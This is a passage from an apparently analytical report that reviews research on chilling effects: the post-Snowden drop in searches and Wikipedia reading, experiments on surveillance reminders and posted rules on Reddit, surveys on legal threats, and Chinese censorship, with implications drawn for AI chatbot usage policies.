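Penney borrowed the idea of using June 2013 as a dividing line from Alex Marthews, who ran a privacy advocacy group, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT. Their paper, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), examined 282 Google search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. They revised it more than once, and the April 2015 version describes the method in detail.

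About half the terms came from the Homeland Security list, this time from across its categories, not just terrorism. About a third were potentially embarrassing terms that people at a start-up incubator in Massachusetts had suggested, such as "eating disorder" and "erectile dysfunction". The last 50 were Google's most popular searches of 2013, which served as a rough control group.

Marthews and Tucker had nearly 6,000 online workers rate terms, rather than assuming that every Homeland Security term would frighten people. Each worker rated one term, which gave about 20 raters per term. The questions included how likely they would be to get into trouble if the US government, or a close friend, found out that they had used the term. On a scale from 1 to 5, "pipe bomb" scored 4 for trouble with the government and "agriculture" scored 1.05. For trouble with a friend, "white power" scored 3.05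 and "lolcats" scored 1.16. Separating the two kinds of trouble was useful because people who fear the state can be expected to drop different searches from people who fear embarrassment.

Their data came from Google Trends, which scores each term's popularity from 0 to 100. The main model was:

search volume of term i in country j in week t = β × (sensitivity of i) × (after the disclosures) + γ(i) + θ(j) + δ(t) + error

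The γ term allows for some words always being more popular than others, θ for differences between countries, and δ for anything that moves all searches in a given week, such as a holiday. This leaves β to measure how much further sensitive terms fell than other terms did after 6 June. When Marthews and Tucker divided the terms into those above and below the average rating, they found these changes in index points:

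| Type of search term | United States | Ten other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average risk of trouble with the government | −3.3 | −1.9 |
| Above-average risk of trouble with a friend | +0.4, not statistically significant | −0.5 |

Americans seem to have cut back on searches that might interest the government, while people elsewhere also cut back a little on personal ones. Marthews and Tucker suggest that countries with more experience of surveillance responded more pragmatically, but they say that ten countries are too few to test this.

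### How large was the fall in searches?

In a note that Wittes (2014) published on the legal site Lawfare as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker put the US fall in government-sensitive searches at around 5%. She had expected to find no effect, while Marthews had thought there might be one. The 2015 version gives a fall of roughly 10% across the eleven countries, but its main estimate is a fall of about 2 points on an index that averages 13, which would be closer to 15%.

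Adding other countries can't account for the increase, because in the 2015 version the effect is larger in the United States than elsewhere. Part of the explanation may be that the 2 points combine the fall in searches for sensitive terms with a slight rise in searches for less sensitive ones after June 2013, which gives a bigger number than a plain before-and-after comparison would. The average of 13 also covers all 282 terms, not only the sensitive ones. Marthews and Tucker don't show how they arrived at 10%, so this is partly guesswork. Penney's published article still cites 5%, as does Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

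It is difficult to be more precise with Google Trends data. The index reflects a term's share of all Google searches, so it can fall when people search more for other things. Google does not fully explain how it calculates the index, and nobody can convert it into a number of missing searches. Coverage is also uneven, because Google had only a minor share of searches in South Korea in 2013, and people in China often reached it through connections that made them appear to be in another country.

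Some people may have moved their sensitive searches elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. This suggests that few searches moved overall, but sensitive searches are a tiny share of the total. Even a small shift could explain part of the fall if most of the people who left Google did so to look up things like nerve agents. Penney acknowledges that Wikipedia readers may also have found the same information on other sites.

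### A keyword list that was already public

Both studies depend on the Homeland Security keyword list, which became public in 2012 and was updated by the department in 2013. The studies don't show that people avoided certain words because they knew the government was looking for them. Such a finding would be a warning to any AI company thinking of publishing its sensitive categories. Penney states that the research does not assume the public knew about the list, and used it only as a practical way to choose articles without picking them by hand.

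The ratings that Marthews and Tucker collected also suggest that the list was a poor guide to what worried people. Besides "dirty bomb", it includes "pork", "cloud" and "sick". Its terms had an average rating of 1.62 for trouble with the government, barely above the 1.59 for the embarrassing terms, which Marthews and Tucker had chosen to be unrelated to national security. Searches fell for terms that sounded dangerous to ordinary people, whether or not those terms were on the list.

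To measure the effect of publishing the list, a researcher would have to compare behaviour before and after its release in 2012. Marthews and Tucker have some incidental evidence on this. As a check, they repeated their analysis on 2012 data as if the disclosures had happened in June of that year, and found no significant change. If the list's release had frightened large numbers of people that summer, the check might have picked it up. But this is weak evidence, because a reaction earlier in the year would have affected both halves of the comparison, and most people had probably never heard of the list.

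Some people who had heard of the list made fun of it. VICE reported on joke tweets written with the listed words, including "Stop holding my love hostage". The jokes show how little a bare list of words explains, because it gives part of a rule without its interpretation or consequences. A farmer who finds "agriculture" on the list can't tell whether searching for crop prices would attract attention. Publishing a list in that form could even create new worries. Publishing an AI company's categories along with examples of permitted questions would be quite different, and neither study tests that.

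### Was terrorism simply in the news less?

The most serious rival explanation is that people had been unusually interested in terrorism that spring and then lost interest. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. In the same week, letters containing the poison ricin arrived at mail facilities in Washington, and North Korea threatened nuclear war for much of the spring. "Ricin" and "north korea" are among the Google search terms, and several of the Wikipedia articles Penney studied concern bombs. If interest in these subjects spiked in April and May, page views and searches would have fallen by the summer even without Snowden's disclosures.

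Views in August 2014 were still below those in April and May 2013, which Penney takes as a sign that the chilling effect lasted. It could equally mean that April and May 2013 were exceptionally busy months, and the immediate drop does look largest when measured from May. The comparison articles don't show which explanation is right, since a bombing would send more people to an article about explosives than to one about bridges.

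Marthews and Tucker reply that their terms cover so many topics that no single news story could have affected searches for all of them. That is a fair point, and at least one story, the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, must have worked against their result by increasing searches for "sarin", one of their more sensitive terms. But the estimate depends heavily on searches for the fairly small group of terms that the raters scored highest, which were mostly about bombs and chemical weapons.

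Their other checks help less with this question than they seem to. Narrowing the comparison to five weeks on either side of 6 June gave a similar result for the United States, but that window begins in early May, when the Boston bombing was still recent. The check on 2012 rules out a regular summer lull, such as one caused by students going on holiday, but not the effects of events specific to 2013.

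Marthews and Tucker also added a count of news stories about Snowden and the NSA to their model, and concluded that news coverage was not driving the change. The estimates with and without this count are identical to three decimal places. This is expected because the count is the same for every search term in a given country and week, so it cannot explain why searches for "pipe bomb" fell further than searches for "iphone 5s". The count also measures coverage of surveillance, while the concern is about coverage of terrorism. A better check would count news stories about each search term separately.

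In *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, the statistician Lumley (2014) found the result interesting but called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Searches for other kinds of privacy-sensitive terms had fallen by a similar amount, so either something else had caused the drop or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. The 2015 version partly answers this by including ratings for trouble with the government and trouble with a friend in the same model, where only the government rating mattered in the United States. However, the two ratings are strongly correlated, and American searches for terms that people would want to keep secret also fell when Marthews and Tucker tested that rating alone.

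These doubts also limit how much the studies can confirm each other. Penney improved on the Google study by using a different website and raw counts instead of an index. But both studies use the same date and take terms from the same list, so an unusual spring would affect both. Independent reanalysis is scarce. In *Leveraging Search Query Trends as a Privacy Preference Proxy*, Sarker, McNamara and Staddon proposed using Google Trends to check what Americans had told Pew about changing their habits after Snowden. That would test the surveys more than it would test whether sensitive searches fell. Penney's later study, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, used a survey to compare several kinds of threat.

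*The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 chapter by Marthews and Tucker, makes a stronger claim: the research allows policymakers to stop asking whether surveillance has a chilling effect and start asking what to do about it. That seems premature while the size and duration of the effect are unsettled, but a small, real drop in the summer of 2013 is still more likely than not. Views of the infrastructure articles barely changed, the 2012 check found no similar drop, and American searches fell mostly for terms people would avoid if they feared the government.

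### Did people really change their habits?

In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Sören Preibusch (2015) looked for changes in privacy behaviour after the same disclosures and found very few. The study used daily data on American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014, with the three weeks before 6 June as the baseline. The data included searches on Microsoft's Bing, visits to Microsoft's privacy statement, and use of tools that hide a person's identity online.

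People were curious about Snowden, but their interest in privacy soon faded. Visits to web pages about surveillance rose by 250%, then returned to normal by the fifth week. The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week, while the share searching for the British royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day of the birth in July. Use of Tor, a network that conceals what people visit, grew by up to 10% for a few weeks, or at most 15,000 extra American users. A far bigger rise in September came from criminals misusing the network. The media kept covering the story, and by the thirtieth week new web pages mentioning Snowden were 18 times as common as on the first day.

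This contradicts the other two studies less directly than it seems to, because Preibusch measured interest in privacy and the use of protective tools, not avoidance of sensitive subjects. Someone who feels uneasy about looking up dirty bombs can easily skip the search without searching Bing for "privacy" or installing Tor, which takes some skill.

Preibusch's results make a lasting chilling effect harder to believe. If people had stopped thinking about surveillance by August 2013, it would be odd for them to keep avoiding articles about terrorism until August 2014, and in growing numbers. Penney replies that Preibusch's data end in January 2014 and come from Bing, whose users may not be typical. Preibusch concedes that using Bing could have biased the results, but cites evidence that it may appeal more to people who care about privacy, which would make the small response more surprising.

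Some awareness did persist. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* found that in 2014, after the initial spike, Google searches about the NSA were still at about twice their earlier level. People may also keep a habit after forgetting what started it, as Sherif's subjects kept to their group's estimate. But fading interest in terrorism could also explain a steady decline in reading, and Penney acknowledges that the data can't show whether the effect continued beyond August 2014. The evidence is much better for an immediate drop than for a permanent one.

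### What people learned in June 2013

Even if the whole effect is real, people were responding to learning about surveillance, not to unclear rules. The United States had no rule against reading about dirty bombs before or after the disclosures. People also didn't learn how the NSA decided whose searches deserved attention. The government's legal memos on the programme stayed secret, and a privacy group failed to obtain them in court. The rules were about as obscure in July 2013 as they had been in May, so their obscurity can't by itself explain the change in reading and searches.

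Secrecy about what the NSA does with people's searches may have made the change larger, since people who learn only that the agency can see their searches may imagine something worse than the truth. Neither study can test this, because the news reached everyone at once and nobody learned which searches mattered to the NSA.

Under the earlier rule, the disclosures could have raised w, the burden of being watched, or p, the perceived chance of being flagged. Penney thinks fear of prosecution was probably not the main reason for the fall, since there was no evidence that the authorities had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia. Penney prefers legal scholar Daniel Solove's account, in which people censor themselves to avoid being put in a file or given a label such as "deviant". If that is right, much of the effect came from w or from stigma as the loss L, and a clear statement of the penalties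 would have reassured fewer people than one might hope.

The disclosures also made government monitoring more transparent, though not by the government's choice, and some people apparently read less as a result. This somewhat supports the earlier worry that a company could raise w by explaining how its staff read flagged conversations. But the company could say in the same explanation that a question about colchicine is allowed, whereas the NSA gave no such assurance about people's searches.

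## Experiments that told people about monitoring, moderation or rules

The Snowden disclosures reached everyone at once, so researchers could only compare behaviour before and after. In an experiment, they can tell a random subset of people that someone is watching, or what the rules are. Other events, such as a bombing in the news, then affect both groups equally. Reminders of surveillance made many people less willing to voice unpopular opinions, but a short list of rules drew far more newcomers into discussions on Reddit. An AI company that explained how it enforces its usage policy would be telling users both that they are being watched and what the rules are.

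### Reminders of surveillance

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, published the best-known of these experiments in 2016. It built on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who believe they are in a minority keep quiet because they fear isolation, which makes their opinion look even rarer. Stoycheff asked whether awareness of government monitoring makes this worse. According to Social Science Space's *International Debate* (2016), the 224 American participants first answered a survey about their politics. Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government could be monitoring them online, showed them a made-up Facebook post about American airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq, and measured how willing they were to give their opinion. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports 255 participants, possibly because it includes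 people whose answers Stoycheff left out.

The reminder affected people differently depending on what they thought of surveillance. Those who supported it spoke up more when they believed most people agreed with them, and less when they believed they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated it reacted the same way but less strongly. Opponents did not show this pattern, but the other two groups made up most of the sample. Stoycheff describes awareness and acceptance of surveillance as altering the link between what people believe others think and their willingness to speak, in the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016).

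An effect of this kind can't be expressed as a share of people silenced. Surveillance could tilt comments towards the majority view without changing their total number, and a study that only counted comments would miss this. Fear of punishment doesn't explain the pattern very well, since people who approve of surveillance presumably fear it less than people who object to it. Penney's account of chilling as conformity fits better. But a question to a chatbot usually lacks the audience of friends and relatives that a Facebook comment has. The toxicology student asking about colchicine doesn't have a majority opinion to consult and can only guess what a reviewer would think.

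In 2022, Stoycheff tested something closer to a company's terms by changing a website's privacy policy. One version mentioned cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors, and another mentioned content moderation. Both made people feel worse, but only the mention of cookies made them less willing to express themselves politically. Some versions added that the practice served US national security. This reduced some of the fear but not the chilling effect, so a company that reassures its users may improve their mood without changing what they do.

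The study sampled 540 Americans, according to the review of earlier research in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). Participants were divided among several versions of the policy, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of moderation. The comparison is still useful because the website stayed the same and only the wording changed. The finding on cookies is surprising because most people dismiss cookie notices every day. People may react to tracking when a researcher makes them read about it and otherwise ignore it.

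### A six-week experiment in Switzerland

Festic and colleagues ran their own experiment in the autumn of 2023, with 827 people representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Participants believed the study was about reading news. Every three days for six weeks, an app showed each of them a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would draw attention to online tracking. Participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject. They could also search for information on it and paste in a link, or say they weren't comfortable doing so. On some subjects they could answer a personal question or decline.

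Each participant saw both kinds of article, so Festic and colleagues could compare the same person's responses to each. Reading about tracking lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 on a five-point scale. It cut the odds of searching by 13% and the odds of answering a personal question by 23%. These are small changes. If 70 of 100 people would normally have searched, a 13% cut in the odds would lower that to about 67. The effect varied between people, and a few seem to have become more comfortable after reading about tracking.

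The articles may have done more than remind people of tracking. In one pair, the control article covered a new abortion ban in some US states, while the tracking article described women deleting period-tracking apps because the authorities might use the data to enforce the ban. Readers of the tracking article learned of a specific danger and that other people were being cautious. Participants' sense of being watched barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5, which is less than the change in their comfort with sharing opinions. Seeing other people's caution could account for some of the effect.

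Festic and colleagues also tested whether participants who happened to get more tracking articles were less comfortable over the whole six weeks than those who got fewer. Those who got more were slightly less willing to search, but the differences for opinions and personal questions were not statistically significant. These nonsignificant results are only weak evidence against a lasting effect, because most people got close to 13 tracking articles out of 19, which left little variation to compare. For opinions, the estimated drop between someone who saw no tracking articles and someone who saw only tracking articles was 0.42, which is larger than the immediate effect but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

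Another null result in their review is more encouraging for openness. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 mostly female Austrian students either facts about data collection or practical skills for protecting their privacy. Neither lesson significantly affected the students' behaviour, and the group that learned facts reported less chilling over time. This suggests that a plain account of how monitoring works needn't frighten people, at least when it comes as a lesson and doesn't describe someone who got into trouble.

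### What people say a legal threat would do

None of these experiments compared monitoring with an unclear rule or a personal warning, but Penney's 2017 survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, presented 1,212 American internet users with hypothetical situations covering all three. The situations included surveillance by the government or an internet company, a vaguely worded law with heavy penalties for harassing or intimidating people online, a legal threat sent to the respondent about something they had posted, and a friend's post about receiving such a threat.

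| Situation | Less likely to speak or write on some topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for | Less likely to share their own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal threat | 75% | 81% | 59% | 72% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| Friend receives a legal threat | Not asked | 76% | 77% | Not asked |
| Vague law | 39% | 69% | Answers evenly spread | 34% |
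| Company surveillance | Not asked | 61% | 65% | Not asked |

The vague law put off far fewer people than the personal threat, and 47% said it would have no effect on what they wrote. This weakens the case that unclear wording is the main problem with usage policies. People can easily ignore a law that nobody has yet applied to them. Surveillance mattered more than a personal threat for searching, which is the closest activity here to asking a chatbot a question. The friend's notice concerned illegal downloads, which may be why it made so many people more careful about searching.

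These answers describe intentions, and some are probably exaggerated. Penney collected them in March 2014, nine months after the Snowden disclosures, when Wikipedia reading about terrorism had fallen by far less than these percentages would suggest. Every respondent considered all the situations in turn, which encourages people to rank them, and there was no control group that answered without a threat to consider. "More careful" is also easy to agree to, and might mean only checking a source. The ranking of the situations is more reliable than the size of any one figure.

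Penney also asked whether people would challenge a legal threat they believed was mistaken. Only 34% said they would, while 36% said they would not and 30% didn't know. Of those who would not or weren't sure, 81% mentioned the cost and 53% wanted to avoid trouble. An appeal to an AI company costs much less than a lawsuit, but the wish to avoid trouble could still stop a student from appealing a wrongful ban.

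Women were somewhat more likely than men to say a personal threat would silence them, but less likely to say the law against cyberbullying would stop them from sharing their own work. Penney suggests that the law made women more willing to share because it protected them from harassment. The association is weak (−0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1), and it would look the same if the law had instead made men more cautious. But the idea that a rule can encourage the people it protects also helps explain what happened when moderators posted rules on Reddit.

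### Posting the rules on r/science

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, each with volunteer moderators who set and enforce their own rules. One of the largest, r/science, had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators in 2016. The moderators were removing roughly half of all comments from newcomers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day experiment in which software posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators did not know which discussions had the rules posted.

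The three-sentence message, as given in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, welcomed readers and warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic. It ended by mentioning the 1,200 moderators, who "encourage respectful discussion". In this report's terms, the message covered the rule, the consequence and part of detection.

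Across 2,190 discussions of journal articles, posting the rules increased newcomers' comments by 70% on average. It also raised the chance that a newcomer's comment complied with the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%. If a discussion would have drawn 100 newcomer comments without the rules posted, moderators would have kept about 53 and removed about 47. With the rules posted, it would draw 170, and moderators would keep about 103 and remove about 67. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two separate averages, but Matias also warns that the number of removals may have risen.

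The software recorded only people who commented, so its data can't show whether the rules improved anyone's behaviour or attracted better-behaved people. The data also leave out anyone who read the ban on medical advice and decided not to ask about a medicine. Some lawful questions may have disappeared even while the total rose.

The published result covers only discussions of articles. An earlier analysis (Matias, 2016) also included 24 question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists. It found that posting a message cut newcomers' comments by 65.5% in those sessions but increased them by 59% in ordinary discussions. Matias had not planned this comparison, and 24 sessions are very few, though a separate model of those sessions gave nearly the same estimate.

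The question-and-answer sessions carried a different message, one the moderators were already using. It was longer and had more instructions, including some for students and academics who wanted to display their credentials. Matias suggests that this emphasis on expertise may have convinced some readers that the community wasn't for them. Or the message may merely have pushed the discussion further down the screen, or put off people who join popular sessions to collect votes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because both the message and the type of discussion changed. But it does show that showing people rules doesn't reliably get them to take part. An AI company that greeted users with a page of instructions and a link for verified professionals might well put off the second-year student.

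Reminders of social norms have also failed to change behaviour in a less natural setting. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered a simulated social media feed. None of the seven types of message significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts, but telling them what other people typically do increased their engagement with fairly harmless posts.

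### Showing the rule while someone is writing

Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested a Reddit feature that responds to a user's draft, whereas Matias's message appeared before anyone started writing. Moderators write rules that look for certain words or patterns, such as one community's rule that titles must end with a question mark. A user whose draft triggers a rule sees a message and may be unable to submit the post until it's fixed. They randomly gave the feature to half of 97,616 people who started writing a post in 33 communities, and followed each person for 28 days.

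People with the feature started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13% fewer, yet 5.8% more of their posts stayed up (plausible range 0.6% to 11.2%). Moderators and automated tools removed 47.3% of submitted posts with the feature, compared with 56.5% without it. Posts made with the feature also attracted more comments and votes. The drop in submissions looks like a chilling effect on its own, even though the rise in surviving posts suggests that the feature encouraged people. Many of the lost submissions would have broken a rule, so much of the 13% drop is what Schauer would call benign, but some people with something acceptable to say may also have given up.

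Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the feature to make people more active in their communities, but the number of days on which people visited fell by 1.4%, which is not statistically significant. Among people who submitted at least one post, those with the feature were active on 14% more days. This comparison is misleading because the feature had discouraged some people from posting, and those who still posted were probably keener to begin with.

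The feature may also have taught some people how to get round the rules. Removals by automated tools fell by 34.9%, but removals by human moderators did not fall, and among people who submitted a post they rose by 17.7%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users changed a word or two to pass the filter while their posts still broke the rules. This comparison again leaves out people who gave up, so the 17.7% may partly reflect who went on to post. The result is still a reason for caution about instant feedback on a keyword filter, which reveals nearly as much as publishing the filter would. A chatbot that told users which phrase had triggered its classifier would carry the same risk.

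### Explaining a removal afterwards

Reddit moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post, and these explanations are the nearest equivalent to notice from a chatbot company. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and more inclined to post again. The survey can't show that the guidelines or explanations caused the difference, because people who read guidelines may be more patient to begin with.

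A second study from 2019, whose abstract appears in the forum post *Transparency in moderation really matters*, linked explanations to later behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. According to *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023), users who received explanations had fewer posts removed afterwards but also posted less. In the survey, by contrast, users who received explanations were more inclined to return. People may not do what they say they will, or moderators may explain removals more often to people who were about to leave anyway. The second study was also observational, so it can't establish why the results differ.

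Jhaver and colleagues then studied bystanders, users who commented in a discussion where a moderator had publicly explained a removal. They matched 9,732 bystanders from two large communities in June 2022 with other users who had similar histories. Afterwards, the bystanders posted more often and replied to other people more than the comparison group did, but moderators removed both groups' posts at the same rate. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that people took the explanations as a sign of a well-run community.

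The way the two groups were chosen offers a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Every bystander had commented in a discussion during June, so all were still active around then. Members of the comparison group only had to have posted at some point in the previous six months, and some had probably lost interest by June. Matching people on their earlier activity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The reported effects are also very large for a single moderator's comment that the bystander may never have read, since the study had no record of what people viewed. It is safer to conclude only that the study found no sign that public explanations scare bystanders away.

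Explanations may still matter because people can easily misread a removal. The much larger study *Who, Why, and How* (2026) covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and sorts a portion of them by the reason given. In about three-fifths of those, the reason was that the account was too new, was unverified or had too few votes from other users, rather than anything the person had written. Only about 3% fell under prohibited content. Without an explanation, a new user whose post about abortion was removed because their account had too few votes could reasonably conclude that the community bans the subject. A chatbot user could draw a similar conclusion when a classifier blocks an answer by mistake.

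### Message, setting or outcome?

The message on r/science mentioned 1,200 moderators and threatened to remove comments, yet newcomers joined in greater numbers, so the mere mention of monitoring doesn't silence people. It seems to matter more whether people can tell what the watcher is looking for and what it can do to them. Moderators on r/science wanted to keep out jokes and abuse, and the worst they threatened was to delete a comment. The reminders of government surveillance gave people no such limits on what the government might look for or do.

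In terms of the earlier rule for when people ask, the message on r/science may have raised w, the burden of being watched, but people also learned from it that L, the loss from a flag, was small. Newcomers who wanted to discuss the article could see that p, their chance of a flag, was lower than they might have feared. Stoycheff's 2022 experiment supports this emphasis on the message, because everyone was in the same setting and being told about moderation did not chill people, while being told about cookies did. But it is one experiment, and no study has compared the r/science rules with a surveillance warning in the same place.

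Publishing rules would probably also have a smaller effect for a chatbot company than it did on Reddit, because the setting is different. Rules against abuse protect newcomers from other users, so posting them raises b, the benefit of taking part, as well as lowering the risk. A student talking privately to a chatbot doesn't need that protection, and rules about poisons restrict what the student can ask without any benefit the student would notice. A clear policy could still correct an exaggerated fear of a ban, but there is little reason to expect 70% more questions.

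The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Stoycheff measured willingness to voice a particular kind of opinion, Festic and colleagues mostly measured comfort, and Matias counted comments of every kind. All three could be right about the same community if posted rules attracted many people and silenced a few with unusual views. Neither Matias nor Stoycheff tested this, because Matias did not track opinions and Stoycheff did not count newcomers. For chatbots, the most informative measure would be the number of lawful questions on sensitive subjects, since a rise in questions about recipes could hide a fall in questions about poisons in the total.

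### What is known about chatbot users

None of these experiments varied what people knew about a chatbot's monitoring or usage policy. The closest is *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), which used chatbots to deliver a message about conduct on another service, Reddit. It randomly assigned users who had posted toxic comments, and who had agreed to take part, either to talk with a chatbot or to a control group. Over the following month, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they posted, how toxic their comments were, or how often moderators acted against them. Volunteers who have agreed to talk about their comments may be hard to intimidate, so the lack of a significant drop in posting is weak evidence about how a student would react to an unexpected warning.

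Koustuv Saha, one of the researchers on the bystander study, argues in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025) that people confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private, and may become guarded once they learn that a company records and reuses it. The argument is based on an analogy with one of Saha's own studies of social media, in which some people who knew researchers were monitoring them posted less often and expressed fewer emotions.

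The analogy is plausible, but chatbots differ from social media in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. People may have more to lose from exposure of a private conversation than of a public post, which would make w larger. But they may forget about monitoring sooner, because a chatbot answers at once and no other person appears to be present. An experiment would have to follow users for weeks to tell a passing reaction from a lasting one. The Swiss study suggests it would also need many more than 827 users if the effects are only a few questions in every hundred.

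## Censorship in China without clear limits, and a model of self-censorship

Unlike the moderators of r/science, who wanted newcomers to understand the rules, Chinese censors may want their rules to stay unclear. Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, argued in 2002 that the Communist Party deliberately leaves its limits vague because people who don't know where a limit is stay well away from it. But other research suggests that most Chinese internet users experience censorship as more of an inconvenience than a threat, and that some who notice it become more eager to read what the censors have hidden.

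### Why a censor might prefer vague limits

In his essay *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, on ChinaFile, Link contrasts China with the Soviet Union, which published handbooks of forbidden phrases and had a large bureaucracy to enforce them. The Chinese Communist Party left writers and editors to judge the risk for themselves. Link compares the Party to a giant anaconda coiled in a chandelier, which rarely moves and whose silent message to the people below is "You yourself decide". They adjust what they do, and after a while the adjustments feel natural. According to Taipei Times (2024), Link said the idea began with the unease he felt when talking to Party officials.

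Link's main example is the 2001 arrest of two sociologists, Gao Zhan, a legal resident of the United States, and Li Shaomin, a US citizen. The authorities accused them of spying and collecting "internal" documents. Many other scholars collected such documents without trouble, and bookshops sold some of them. Because scholars didn't know exactly what Gao had done wrong, anything might have been the reason, and they couldn't check their own work against it. One young professor studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, and didn't expect her topic to cause trouble. She still cancelled a research trip because she had no idea what would.

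According to Link, a vague accusation frightens more people than a precise one and makes each of them give up more activities. It also helps interrogators, who can demand a confession without revealing what they know, and it lets leaders punish whomever they like while still citing a rule.

The evidence for the first two claims is anecdotal. Link guessed that a record number of overseas Chinese scholars cancelled trips that summer but had no statistics. The scholars had also just learned that China was arresting people like them, which would have deterred some from travelling even if the charges had been clear. The Tang historian's case is more persuasive because a precise account of the offence would probably have reassured her.

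### Learning the limits from other people's punishment

*Pressing Back* (Hassid, 2010), a dissertation based on 14 months of fieldwork, describes Chinese journalists working under a "regime of uncertainty". They knew some of the limits. The Party's Central Publicity Department sent briefings that banned particular stories, and everyone knew to avoid a few subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. For everything else, the censors usually decided after publication, and a story they had praised one week could get a reporter into trouble the next. About 30 of more than 173,000 registered journalists (0.017%) were in prison, but Hassid argues that uncertainty greatly amplified the effect of those few punishments.

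In April 2003 the *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported that staff at a detention centre in Guangzhou had beaten a young designer, Sun Zhigang, to death. The police had picked Sun up for not carrying a residence permit. The story caused such an outcry that the government repealed the law behind the detention centres. Months later, police detained the paper's top editor and six other officials, and two of its staff eventually went to prison for corruption. Many journalists believed that the authorities were punishing the paper for its reporting.

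Hassid and the political scientist Rachel Stern, who studied lawyers as well as journalists, call the stories that circulate after such events "control parables". Colleagues explain why someone was punished, often by blaming the victim for going too far, and then treat the lesson they draw as a rule. The rule may be wrong. Hassid could not establish whether central or local officials had ordered the arrests in Guangzhou, so one reporter might have learned never to write about police violence and another only to avoid embarrassing that province.

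A parable can also make the danger seem greater than it is. In *long shadows of Chinese blacklists*, posted on the academic mailing list MCLC, Link recalls a student who had heard that China keeps a blacklist and asked whether to take an internship with Human Rights Watch. Link told her the internship wouldn't ruin her future, but she turned it down.

Uncertainty made a few journalists bolder. The censors had left many subjects without an outright ban, so a reporter with good timing and some political cover could publish an exposé of local corruption and plausibly deny having broken a rule. Chinese journalists call this playing "edge ball", after a table tennis shot that just clips the edge of the table.

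It is harder to establish whether the vagueness is deliberate. A former editor told Hassid that a senior official had opposed a national press law because journalists "would know everything". In 2007 the censors gave each publication 12 points and threatened to close any that lost them all, apparently without disclosing how many points a publication would lose for each offence. But Hassid acknowledges that nobody had studied the department's inner workings closely enough to be sure of its motives, and rivalry between central and local agencies could produce similar confusion by accident.

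Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s offers a rough comparison. Its authoritarian government also controlled the press, but set explicit limits and mostly followed formal legal procedures. Hassid argues that Taiwanese journalists were bolder because they knew how far they could go. Taiwan was also moving towards democracy in the 1980s, so clarity may explain only part of their boldness. The comparison supports the case for publishing rules, but one publisher used a published procedure to get round them, obtaining three licences so that when the government suspended a magazine, it could reappear under another licence.

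*Does Internet Censorship Stifle or Spark Protest?*, in Chicago Policy Review, describes a survey of 2,188 Chinese university students that measured their awareness of internet law separately from their sense of being censored. The results suggest that knowing the rules may make students less inhibited. But students who already speak out about politics may be more likely to learn the law, so the survey is weak support for publishing rules.

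### Inconvenience and distraction

*Censored* (Roberts, 2018) divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threats and punishment, which the government aims mostly at people with a wide audience, such as journalists and activists. Ordinary people run little risk of punishment for reading something forbidden, and most of them never try. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach. For example, the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, forces people to find and pay for a virtual private network (VPN) to get round it. Flooding buries a subject under irrelevant or distracting posts.

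In a 2015 survey of urban residents that Roberts analysed, only 5% had ever got past the Great Firewall. The others mostly said doing so was inconvenient, they didn't know how, or they had no reason to. Fear was not the main obstacle. Some may have been reluctant to admit fear to an interviewer, but many had never heard of the firewall, so they could hardly have been afraid of evading it. Only about half of those who used the internet knew that it existed and that people could get round it.

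When people did notice censorship, it often failed to silence them. Roberts compared pairs of similar social media users who had written similar posts, only one of which censors had removed. Users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. The censors may have targeted the more provocative writers, which would exaggerate this result. But in a separate experiment, people who saw an imitation of a blocked web page were also more likely to keep trying to read about the topic, and less likely to say they supported internet regulation.

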